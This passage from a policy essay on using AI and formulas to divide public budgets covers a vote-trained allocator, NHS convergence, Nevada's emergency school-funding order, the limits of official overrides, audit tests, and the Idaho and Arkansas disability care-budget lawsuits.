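The human rivals were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. The AI's narrowest win was over the liberal egalitarian rule, and it may have lost to that rule when the rich player had 10 coins and the others had 2. In that case, only 47.4% preferred the AI's rule, a result statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

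An allocator that misjudges how people will respond can harm the people it favours. The AI trained on purely self-interested players did badly for this reason. In unequal games it paid mostly the poor players, the rich player stopped contributing, and the whole group, including the poor, ended up with less.

#### From a game to a budget

Training on votes relieves AI researchers of less of the burden of choosing an objective than Koster and colleagues suggest, because the researchers still chose who voted, what the votes were about and that a majority should win. The poorer players also made up three-quarters of the voters in every unequal game. In a real budget, the people in greatest need are often a minority, like the residents of C, and a system trained to win votes could learn to ignore them. The researchers acknowledge this danger and suggest adding protections for minorities to the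 objective. They also deny that their results support "AI government".

Players in the game could try both rules before voting, but citizens can't try two health budgets before choosing one. The players also all wanted coins, so none of them had to judge whether dialysis mattered more than home care.

A later paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), uses a harder game, in which each payment shrinks a shared pool that recovers only if players give something back. An allocator that pays out too much can empty the pool. This time the researchers trained the allocator to maximise the players' total return, not their votes. They then used what it had learned to write a simpler rule, which performed about as well and was more popular. A ministry could likewise use AI to search for promising rules that people can then read, debate and put into law.

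*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a planner that divides many small, overlapping pools in a network. This setup is a little closer to that of neighbouring councils whose residents use each other's services. But the participants are simulated, so the study can't show what real people would accept.

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, doubt that such methods can settle controversial questions. They argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and giving AI a written "constitution" all fail to provide political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree about morals. A binding vote by the affected residents would have a better claim to legitimacy than the preferences of paid online participants, but that claim would come from the law that made the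 vote binding, not from the training method.

### Which body should write each part?

Legislatures, expert committees, citizens' assemblies and systems that learn preferences have different weaknesses. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, usually chosen at random, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

| Item | Who should decide | Who can help |
|---|---|---|
| Population served | Legislature | Experts, by estimating who is missing |
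| Meaning of need | Legislature | Citizens' assembly and people who use the service |
| Rule of division | Legislature, from worked options | Experts, assembly and learned preferences |
| Guaranteed minimum | Legislature, in advance | Assembly |
| Limit on yearly change | Minister or agency, within legal limits | Managers of the services |
| Treatment of uncertainty | Expert committee, except where a value choice remains | Legislature, for that choice |

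Experts can estimate how many people a census missed, but they have no special authority to decide whether undocumented migrants should count in the population a budget serves. Legislators have that authority, but their voters may gain by excluding people who can't vote. Constitutional rights matter here for that reason. Choosing an assembly at random helps only if the list from which members are drawn includes those people. Similarly, a system that learns preferences can't learn from people who never took part.

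An assembly is most useful for deciding what counts as need, because its members have time to hear what living with a disability involves. But even a fair lottery can miss small groups. If 1% of residents are homeless, an assembly of 100 has about a 37% chance of including none of them, so organisers should invite such groups separately. Experts may prefer a definition that suits their data, and a system that learns from votes may measure what people want rather than what they need.

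Few legislators could write the formula that divides a budget among districts, but they can choose between complete versions if experts show how much each would pay every district. To make favouritism harder, they could debate the principle using anonymous districts before they see the real names, though some would guess which district was theirs. Members of a citizens' assembly don't have to win re-election, so they may find it easier to accept a rule that costs their own area money, but voters can't remove them if they choose badly.

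A legislature should set the **guaranteed minimum** in advance and make it binding. An allocator trained to win majorities would be poorly suited to setting it, because the minimum exists partly to protect people whom majorities neglect. An assembly can judge what level seems decent, with experts advising on what a basic service costs.

Setting a limit on yearly budget changes requires knowing how quickly a clinic can hire nurses or a school can close a building. Service managers know this better than statisticians, but those who would lose money have a reason to ask for delay. An agency can weigh their evidence and choose the limit, within a range set by legislators. A citizens' assembly could say how much disruption residents would tolerate. A learned system that maximised votes might delay cuts for as long as the losers outnumbered the winners.

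**Treatment of uncertainty.** Experts are best at estimating the size of an error, but they can't calculate who should get the benefit of the doubt, so the legislature should decide that. Learned preferences are a particularly weak basis for that decision because they are uncertain estimates themselves.

### How the NHS separates need from speed

England's health service already splits some of these choices between two bodies. The Advisory Committee on Resource Allocation, whose members include academics, GPs, NHS managers and public health experts, recommends the formula for each area's target funding. The committee has no say over how quickly areas move from their present funding towards their targets, which NHS England decides under a policy it calls convergence.

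For 2026/27 to 2028/29, areas more than 3% below target after ordinary growth get an extra 0.5% a year, and those more than 3% above get 0.5% less. The adjustment is smaller for areas nearer their target. NHS England aims to keep services stable in areas that are above target and to give areas below it no more extra money than they can use effectively. It also wants to avoid moving money because of small fluctuations in the data.

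Suppose an area's target is £2 billion and its funding starts 5%, or £100m, below that. If nothing else changes, it will still be about 3.5%, or £70m, short after three years, and about 1.5% short after ten years if the same rules continue.

The speed of convergence also limits how much the committee's advice can change budgets. For an area within 2.5% of its target, the yearly adjustment is a tenth of the gap. If the committee finds that an area 1% below target needs 1% more than it had thought, the gap grows to about 2% and the adjustment rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. On a £2 billion budget, the finding raises the area's target by about £20m a year but its funding by only about £2m in the first year. Even if the committee spent years improving its estimates of need, NHS England could largely cancel the effect by slowing convergence.

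Separating the roles is still better than combining them. If one body held both, it could avoid a painful cut by quietly lowering its estimate of need elsewhere, and the figures would no longer show which areas were underfunded. At present, NHS England has to leave the estimate alone and admit that an area is below target. It publishes the targets, the actual allocations and the calculation code, so outsiders can see how much funding areas miss while allocations move slowly towards the targets.

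Voters elect neither body, so the arrangement depends on ministers and Parliament being willing to question them. Some money for particular priorities bypasses the formula. But other allocators could divide the decisions in the same way. A committee could approve the model's estimates of need, an agency could set the speed, and an elected body could authorise the limits on both.

### Do officials correct a model's mistakes?

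Officials may have information that a model lacks, such as news that a factory closed last week. They may also be prejudiced, impatient or inclined to favouritism. Most research on overrides concerns decisions about individual people, and its results are mixed.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A model gave each report of possible abuse or neglect a risk score, and staff decided whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

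*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of bail judges performed worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a moderate-risk defendant who was Black than for a similar defendant who was white.

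An official can catch most of a model's mistakes and still make the results worse. Suppose a model sets 100 grants and gets 10 badly wrong. An official overrides 20 grants, including eight of the wrong ones, and corrects those eight. But the other 12 were right and are now wrong, so the number of bad grants has risen from 10 to 14. The official can still truthfully point to eight of the model's serious errors. To find out whether overrides help, a government has to record all of them and check later how they turned out.

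Budget decisions are more tempting to abuse than most of these others. A child-protection worker rarely gains from investigating one family instead of another, but a minister may gain votes by raising one district's grant. When Australia's sports minister replaced an agency's rankings, the changes followed a written plan to favour marginal and targeted seats. So although the child-protection study shows that attentive staff can spot errors, it does not show that politicians would use the same power well.

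An override that corrects an error can look the same to outsiders as one that favours an ally. In either case, a minister might add £5m to a district's grant and say that the formula missed something. As with a minister who favours coastal towns, the test is whether every district with the same problem gets the same treatment.

### Nevada's emergency order

In September 2026, Nevada Governor Joe Lombardo approved an emergency regulation that replaced part of the state's school funding formula. The regulation concerned enrolment counts, not the GRAD score, but it shows how officials can override a formula when they find its result intolerable.

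State law normally requires Nevada to adjust school funding using quarterly counts. Sheehan (2026), in *Governor Lombardo Stops CCSD's Midyear Cuts After Enrollment Collapse*, reported that Clark County's school district had lost more than 10,000 pupils in a year, while its planners had expected to lose about 5,700. The drop was worth more than $100 million in state funding. The district said it would have to cut $51.6 million midyear, which put about 577 jobs at risk.

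The regulation required the state to use the enrolment figures that legislators had approved in their last session. A statement from the governor's office presented this as a way to avoid mid-year cuts (Elko Daily Free Press, *Lombardo approves emergency school funding regulation*, 2026). The order was limited to 120 days. Victor Wakefield, the state schools superintendent, said it would allow time to find a long-term solution (Hernandez, *Lombardo approves emergency funding for districts struggling with enrollment dips*, 2026).

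There is no sign that the counts were wrong; the pupils had left, and the formula worked as designed. The order addressed how quickly funding was cut, which a limit on yearly change could have settled in advance. Nevada's school funding commission had recommended protection for enrolment losses beyond 3%, but even that would have helped only a little. Clark County had about 278,000 pupils on 1 October, so a loss of 10,000 was about 3.5%, and the protection would have covered only around 1,400 of those pupils.

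The governor's order looks more like a response to a real emergency than a favour to a political ally. He issued it less than six weeks before Nevada's election for governor, and it spared the state's largest school district from unpopular layoffs. But leaders of both parties supported it, and legislators had approved both the money and the replacement figures before anyone knew how many pupils would leave, so he could not choose figures to suit particular districts. Sheehan still wanted the order to have a clear public price, which is fair because the state was paying for pupils who were no longer there.

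The order's 120 days, counted from 25 September, end on 23 January, but the legislature does not meet until February. Unless something else replaces the order, the quarterly counts could return shortly before the legislators who can change them meet.

Legislators will then consider Senate Bill 89, which calls for a single October count. Focal News reports that the bill would use the previous year's count, but growing districts could use a measure based on their recent growth if it gave them more. If a district deliberately shrank, for example by dropping a grade, to keep money for pupils it no longer taught, it would have to use the current year's count. If the bill passes, it will turn an emergency exception in Nevada into a rule that applies every year.

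### How to limit overrides

Whoever overrides a result should publish the original figure, the new one, the reason, and who will pay for the difference. If the total is fixed, the other districts should know how much each has lost. Publishing the reason also lets other districts claim the same treatment. Publication won't stop a politician from inventing a respectable reason, so officials should record the reason before they calculate which districts would benefit.

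Some reasons need to stay private for a while, for example if a district's accounts are under investigation for fraud. An independent auditor could see them immediately and decide when to release them. The exception should cover only the sensitive details, because a minister can usually publish the amount without harming an investigation.

An override with an expiry date forces someone to review it. Without one, an emergency grant can become part of the starting point for next year's budget and last for years. But the deadline works only if it falls when someone can act on it, and Nevada's may not. Letting a minister renew an override repeatedly is little better than having no deadline, so after one renewal the decision should go to the legislature.

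Requiring legislators to confirm a minister's override makes it harder for one person to reward an ally, and it gives opponents a chance to ask questions. A vote also takes time, which matters when a district can't pay its teachers next month. To avoid the delay, a government can let the minister act at once but cancel the override unless legislators confirm it within, say, 60 days. Nevada's legislature normally meets only every other year, so a smaller committee of legislators would have to vote between sessions.

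A vote to confirm an override does not prove that it was fair, because the ruling party may have the votes to approve favours for its own districts. Small corrections don't need a vote. If a clerk typed 1,300 pupils instead of 3,100, officials should fix the number and publish the correction. A sensible rule would require a vote only for overrides above a certain amount, and would add together small overrides for the same district so that nobody can avoid the vote by splitting up a large favour.

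An official can reject an allocator's result only if there is a workable fallback. Nevada had figures that legislators had already approved. A ministry that had relied on a model for ten years might have no staff who could run the old formula, and recipients would still need their money on the first of the month. Officials might then accept a result they believed was wrong.

The fallback should be simple enough to calculate without the model or its supplier. Last year's shares are the easiest choice, but they give some recipients a reason to attack the model. In the earlier three-council example, council A received £120m under the old grants and £90m under the new formula. If officials restored the old grants when the formula was in doubt, A would gain £30m a year by casting doubt on it. A fallback halfway between the old and new grants would reduce A's gain to £15m, but officials would have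 to calculate it while they still trusted the new figures.

Ministries should also rehearse switching from the model to the fallback. Once a year, staff could calculate every grant using the fallback, compare the results with the model's and publish both. This would show whether the fallback still works and which recipients would gain from its use.

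## How can an allocation be audited and challenged?

An override requires an official to agree that a result is wrong, so recipients who can't persuade one need another way to challenge it. An audit can find the mistake, but correcting it may take an appeal or a court case. Courts have been much more willing to help a person whose own budget was cut than to help a district whose grant was too small.

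### Six tests, in order

The order of the tests matters because failing an early one can make later results meaningless. If a model's records leave out people who never received care, its errors may look small and equal across groups only because the auditor checked nobody outside the records. The table uses the imaginary grant for help at home, which pays districts according to the hours of help their residents need.

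| Test | Data needed | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Who is missing? Compare the records with an independent count. | A census or household survey that includes people who get no service | Some districts lose money because the records omit their residents |
| Does the target match the need? Compare predicted hours with the hours that assessors find on home visits. | Visits to a random sample of residents, with or without care | The model predicts something else, such as hours already paid for |
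| Do errors differ by group? Compare predictions for people with the same assessed need. | The same visits, plus each person's age, disability, ethnicity and district | People with equal needs bring in unequal amounts |
| How far does each share move? Recalculate the grants under other reasonable choices. | The code, the data and a list of the choices made | A grant depends on a choice that someone should defend in public |
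| Are the results stable? Repeat the calculation on the same data, then compare years. | Saved results and several years of records | Money moves when need has not changed |
| Did the money improve anything? Compare outcomes with those of similar districts that got less. | Outcomes before and after, and a comparison group | The grant was too small, the district spent it badly, or it went to people it could not help |

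An allocation can fail the first test because of a definition. *Building Fairer Futures* (Le and Espinoza, 2024), a report on how American governments use AI to share out public resources, gives the example of a model that counts people as homeless only if they have used a shelter. The model misses anyone who avoids shelters because they feel unsafe, and collecting more shelter records will not fix this.

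The second test applies to a model Le and Espinoza describe in Los Angeles County, which predicts whether a child will enter foster care. Children with high scores get a faster response and more experienced caseworkers. If the model had predicted hospital stays instead, other children might have come first. An auditor can check how well the model predicts foster care, but the county has to justify using foster care to represent a child's need for help. The American hospital's algorithm failed this test even though it predicted cost well.

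The third test often needs information that agencies don't hold. A department that never records ethnicity can't compare errors by ethnicity, though an auditor can ask the people in the sample for theirs.

Two American tools for finding "disadvantaged" neighbourhoods show why the fourth test matters. California's tool gives a neighbourhood a higher score as pollution, poverty and other burdens accumulate. A federal tool counted a neighbourhood if it met any one of eight thresholds, so a place that narrowly missed all eight would not qualify, however severe its combined burdens. Le and Espinoza warn that this method could underrepresent communities of colour. They also cite an analysis of 2,007 Californian census areas, in which being labelled disadvantaged increased an area's funding by 104%. An auditor should therefore publish a range for every recipient, such as "£40m, or between £34m and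 £47m under other reasonable choices". The range shows a district how much of its grant depends on judgement, though a wide range does not prove that £40m is wrong.

For the fifth test, the auditor has to separate changes in people from changes in the measure. In Nevada, a pupil's removal from the at-risk list is a reason to doubt the score if the pupil's score crossed the cut-off, but not if the pupil had moved away.

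The 104% increase in California is not enough to answer the last question, because it measures money received and not whether residents became healthier. The US Department of Energy planned to compare households' energy spending before and after its grants. That would help, but if bills fell by 10% both in the neighbourhoods with grants and everywhere else, the grants probably had no effect on bills. Comparing neighbourhoods just above and just below a cut-off would give better evidence.

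#### How a good average can hide a bad grant

Suppose a model estimates need in 100 districts. Ninety-nine have 100,000 residents each, and the model's estimates for them are off by 1%. The last has 5,000 residents, and the model underestimates its need by 40%. Weighted by population, the average error is about 1.02%, compared with 1% if the small district's estimate were as accurate as the others. An auditor who looked only at the average would hardly notice the difference.

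At £1,000 per resident, the small district needs £5m but gets about £3m, so it might have to close its only day centre. Correcting the error would cost the other districts about 20p per resident.

Small districts are also harder to check. If only 20 residents of a district need intensive care, two unusual cases can make a good estimate look bad or a bad one look good. An auditor can combine several years of data or send assessors to visit all 20 people.

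### How Idaho set disabled people's care budgets

Idaho's health department used a budget formula for years without running most of these tests. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities received care through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. They qualified for institutional care but had chosen to live at home or elsewhere in the community.

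The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the department set their budgets:

1. Once a year, an assessor visited the person, along with a guardian or relative, and recorded the person's needs on a form of about six pages.
2. Software turned the answers into dollars. It began with a fixed sum, then added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman it began with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before making further changes.
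3. The final figure became her budget for the year, and she had to draw up a care plan that cost no more.
4. A care manager employed by the department approved or rejected the plan.

In July 2011 the department changed the formula's variables, weights and starting sum. According to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service, many people then received lower budgets, and the notices did not explain why. The plaintiffs alleged in their complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, that some cuts were as high as 42%. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group that represented the plaintiffs, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the department called its reasons "trade secrets".

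K.W. and other plaintiffs sued Richard Armstrong, the head of the department, in January 2012. The court stopped the cuts and later extended this protection to everyone in the programme. ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* puts the value of that extension at over $16 million.

#### What was wrong with the formula

The department had built the formula from records for 2009 and 2010. It started with 3,512 records and threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. It dropped another 643 because their identity numbers matched nothing in its systems, and others because they were incomplete or impossible, including one that gave one person a budget of $24 million. The software used the remaining 733 records, 21% of the original set. One region had too few records, which the department's analyst blamed on a change in how it kept them.

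The department replied that 733 was still a statistically adequate sample. But a large sample reduces only random error. If one region loses more records than others, the formula may fit that region badly no matter how many remain. The court added that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

The department also pointed out that the average person spent less than their budget. Judge B. Lynn Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics". The department's own staff estimated that the formula gave too little to up to 10% or 15% of people, or about 360 to 540 people. Before the department abolished human reviews, people could request one, and reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they looked at. Those with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to ask, so this does not mean that 62% of all budgets were too low.

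The department knew it should update the formula every year, but it had not done so. It also had not checked how many people received too little. A manager testified that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing the formula during the lawsuit. Any error the department found could have helped the plaintiffs. This incentive to stop testing is a good reason to make regular tests a legal duty before anyone sues.

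#### An appeal that few people could use

A person who thought the budget was too low could ask one of two managers to raise it. The managers could do so only for "health and safety", a phrase that neither the law nor the department had defined, and they did not have to explain a refusal. The person could then go to a formal hearing, but the hearing officer had no power to change the budget.

Preparing an appeal took many hours, and most helpers were not paid for the time. Almost 39% of people in the programme had no legal guardian. One care coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice of their budget.

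Appellants also could not use the main evidence. Assessors scored each person's abilities and behaviour in a booklet of about 20 pages, then copied the scores onto worksheets by hand. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The booklet's publisher held the copyright, so people could look at their answers but not copy them, and hearing officers would not make the department produce the booklet.

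#### What the court required

In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. This violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes something away. He gave the department 90 days to produce four plans:

- to improve the formula and test it regularly
- to define "health and safety" and list the evidence that would prove it
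- to let people see the relevant parts of the booklet and use them in an appeal
- to find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut.

He also rejected the department's third draft of a budget notice because an assessor could still fill it in without giving the reason for a cut.

Winmill dismissed the plaintiffs' claim that the budget limits were discriminatory on their face, and he refused to rule that every cut put people at serious risk of ending up in an institution. The ruling controlled how Idaho could calculate a budget and what it had to explain, but did not set how much Idaho had to spend.

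#### Ten years without a new formula

The two sides settled, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised a new budgeting system, ideally within two years. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers helped choose a new assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale. The court later set a deadline of June 2022.

In late 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked that people be allowed to see the manual that assessors used. They narrowed the request to people whose budgets were falling and who signed a copyright notice. The publisher, an association of disability professionals, would not allow it "under any circumstances", according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023). The publisher was selling the same manual on its public website, where nothing explicitly stopped anyone from buying a copy.

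The publisher announced in April 2023 that it would not renew its contract. That August, Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that hiding the manual throughout the process "defies logic", as quoted by the ACLU of Idaho. The state had to look for another assessment.

The department still had no new system when the US District Court for the District of Idaho issued its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025). Winmill held the department in civil contempt because it had delayed the launch without asking the court for more time, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He accepted that it had made serious efforts and that nobody had foreseen the dispute over the manual. After 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise settlements like this one. He had already appointed a special master, an outside expert who reports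 to the court, to help the two sides choose a replacement.

In January 2026 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). Each person's budget stays at the highest level it has reached since July 2011, according to the department's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs therefore won lasting protection from cuts, but not a reliable measure of need. People keep their old budget even if they need less help than in 2011, and they have to prove a risk to health or safety to get a larger one.

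### Two missing diagnoses in Arkansas

Arkansas had a similar dispute with a different result. Until 2016, nurses used their judgement to decide how many hours of help disabled people received with tasks such as dressing and bathing. The state then switched to an algorithm, which set the hours from answers to a questionnaire.

People with severe physical disabilities sued in January 2017. According to Justia's summary of the state supreme court's first ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), they claimed that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, which would reduce 40 hours a week to about 23. The court upheld a temporary ban on cutting the plaintiffs' hours and let them sue without first going through the agency's appeals process.

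During the lawsuit, advocates discovered that the software did not properly account for diabetes and cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reported that the vendor's mistake was accidental and reduced care hours for hundreds of people. An audit of errors by group, for example one comparing the algorithm's hours with nurses' assessments for people with each condition, could have found the mistake before anyone lost care.

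In May 2018 the judge ruled against the state because it had not told the public enough about the change when it adopted the rule, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. His decision did not rest on the algorithm's accuracy. He barred the state from using the algorithm until it adopted the rule properly. The state then issued an emergency rule, and the judge held the state in contempt. He lifted the ban once the state had taken public comments, held five hearings and passed a permanent rule. The state supreme court later overturned the contempt decision by five votes to two.

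The ban also hurt people who were waiting for care. When it ended in October 2018, the state had almost 2,400 applications to process and more than 2,800 overdue assessments, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the state could have gone back to using nurses. A ban on an algorithm does less harm if the government has a fallback ready.

Arkansas switched to another method in January 2019, and new complaints followed. Three people sued over how the state had notified them of benefit cuts and handled their appeals, and in December 2022 a federal appeals court let their lawsuit continue, as reported in Health Law Weekly's *Eighth Circuit Allows Medicaid Beneficiaries’ Action Against Arkansas Officials over Benefit Reductions* (2022). The state settled for $460,000 and promised changes to prevent improper cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas (2023).

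Idaho's court examined the formula and required the state to test it, whereas Arkansas's court considered how the state had adopted its rule. The Arkansas approach was quicker, but a state can lawfully adopt an inaccurate algorithm if it follows the right procedure. Such disputes continue, and in May 2026 the Wisconsin Board for People with Developmental Disabilities (2026) noted that a disabled person in Nebraska had sued over the state's new assessment system.

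The two sides also disagree about how much people have to understand. IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, from a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, quotes Eppink, a lawyer for the Idaho plaintiffs, who argued that a system too complex to explain to the people it affects is not working as it should. Brant Fries, who designed the Arkansas algorithm, found this "really strange". He sympathized with those who lost hours of care, and he advises governments to let existing recipients keep their care or to reduce it gradually.

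Fries has a point, since few patients understand the statistics behind a medical test either. But if a woman with cerebral palsy can see the list of conditions the software counted, she can notice that hers is missing without understanding the statistics.

### When the formula underfunds a district

The Idaho plaintiffs could sue because each had a legal interest in their own benefits. A district's residents usually have a weaker basis for suing. To bring a case in an American federal court, a person must have standing, which means showing an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could repair.

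Suppose an error in a formula costs a district $2m, and a disabled resident gets no help at home. To challenge the error in court, she would have to show that the district would have spent some of the $2m on her, but it might have spent the money on repairing a road instead. The district itself has clearly lost money, but federal courts generally treat local governments as creations of their state and rarely let them use the US Constitution against that state.

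State courts can be more open. In 1989 Kentucky's supreme court ruled for a group of 66 school districts and found the state's whole school system unconstitutional. But a case can fail even when a court agrees to hear it:

- In 1973 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge by parents in a poor Texas school district, by five votes to four. It held that the US Constitution does not guarantee a right to education.
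- In 2022 Nevada's supreme court dismissed a case in which parents argued that the state spent too little on schools. It held that this was a political question for the legislature.
- In 2015 the UK Supreme Court dismissed, by four votes to three, a case brought by councils in northern England over how ministers had divided European funds among regions. The majority gave ministers wide freedom to make such decisions.

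In 2015, while the K.W. plaintiffs were winning on appeal, the US Supreme Court ruled that companies providing care under Idaho's Medicaid programme could not sue to make it pay higher rates. The 2026 document for Idaho's legislators includes an option to cut such rates, which would leave them 10% lower than in September 2025. A disabled person's budget can therefore be safe while care companies are paid less for each hour of care.

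Judges have good reason to be cautious about formulas. If a court gives one district £2m more from a fixed total, other districts lose £2m, and they may not have been part of the case. A right to challenge the figures outside court can avoid some of this. The US Census Bureau, for example, lets local governments challenge its yearly population estimates with their own records. A ministry could do the same for a need weight by publishing draft grants, giving each district its data and answering objections before it pays anyone. It could also hold back a small reserve for corrections, such as £1.5m (0.5%) of a £300m budget.

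### What the law requires

Governments have begun to write such duties into law and policy, mostly for decisions about individuals. As of December 2026, the rules vary widely.

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. Before using one, a public body must assess whom it will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what will happen if it goes wrong. Someone harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The benefits category concerns decisions about people, so it does not cover a formula that divides a grant among municipalities. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people,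 which would rule out many traditional formulas.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before they use an automated system to make or support an administrative decision. The assessment places the system at one of four levels of impact, and higher levels require more human involvement and fuller explanations. Departments must also test for bias and tell people how to contest a result. The levels take account of effects on communities as well as individuals, so the directive could apply to a federal grant to a town if officials used such a system to award it. The directive does not bind the provinces, and it matters less for transfers whose formulas Parliament has put into law.

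In the United States, a memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test it before use, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. They had until April 2026 to comply, and they can waive some requirements. The definition of "high-impact" covers effects on organisations as well as individuals, so it could include a federal grant to a school district if AI were the main basis for the decision. The memorandum does not bind states, so it would not have prevented Idaho, Arkansas or Nevada from using their systems.

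UK government policy requires central departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The record describes the tool's purpose, data and risks, and the part people play. A model that sets grants to councils could fall under this policy, although councils do not have to publish records of their own tools. A record can help a council work out what to challenge, but it does not give the council a right to a correction.

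### Who should carry out the audit?

Public auditors have the strongest powers to obtain documents and testimony, as in the case of Australia's sports grants. But they usually start work after the money has been paid out, and some aren't allowed to question the merits of a policy's objectives. The UK's National Audit Office, for example, could report that a formula misses its target but not that the target is wrong.

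Outside researchers are often better placed to examine the statistics, as the peer reviewers of England's council formula did. But they depend on access, and WestEd could not examine the weights in Nevada's GRAD score because they were secret. Researchers also choose what to study, so they may never examine a formula for rural bus grants.

Affected people notice mistakes that neither group is looking for, such as an illness that is no longer counted. In Idaho, people who used the services also influenced who would oversee the new system. They listed what they wanted from the special master, including clear communication, a tour of the state and someone who would "treat us like human beings". ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) reports that the person chosen, Ruby Moore, agreed to these terms.

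Lawsuits are an expensive way to use that knowledge. By 2016 the Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers had earned $400,234 in fees, partly for investigating the formula, and the court ordered the state to pay them. People without lawyers may never learn that others have the same problem. An auditor could find shared problems much more cheaply by collecting all the appeals against a formula and looking for patterns, such as several appeals from people with the same diagnosis.

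A vendor's secrecy can obstruct all three kinds of auditor. The publisher of Idaho's first assessment argued that disclosure would reduce its sales and let people rehearse their answers. The second objection, that secrecy prevents gaming, is a common one. Winmill thought both risks were manageable because people could be shown only the pages that affected their scores and ordered not to share them.

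Audit and disclosure terms are much easier to settle before signing a contract. The ACLU of Idaho reports that 20 states and Washington, D.C. used the Supports Intensity Scale, so Idaho may have assumed that the terms were acceptable. A government can ask every bidder to let auditors rerun the system, and to let each recipient see the data, scoring rules and instructions behind their own result. It should also require a copy of the data and past results when a contract ends. Some vendors will refuse, but the government will learn this before it has spent years preparing to use their product.
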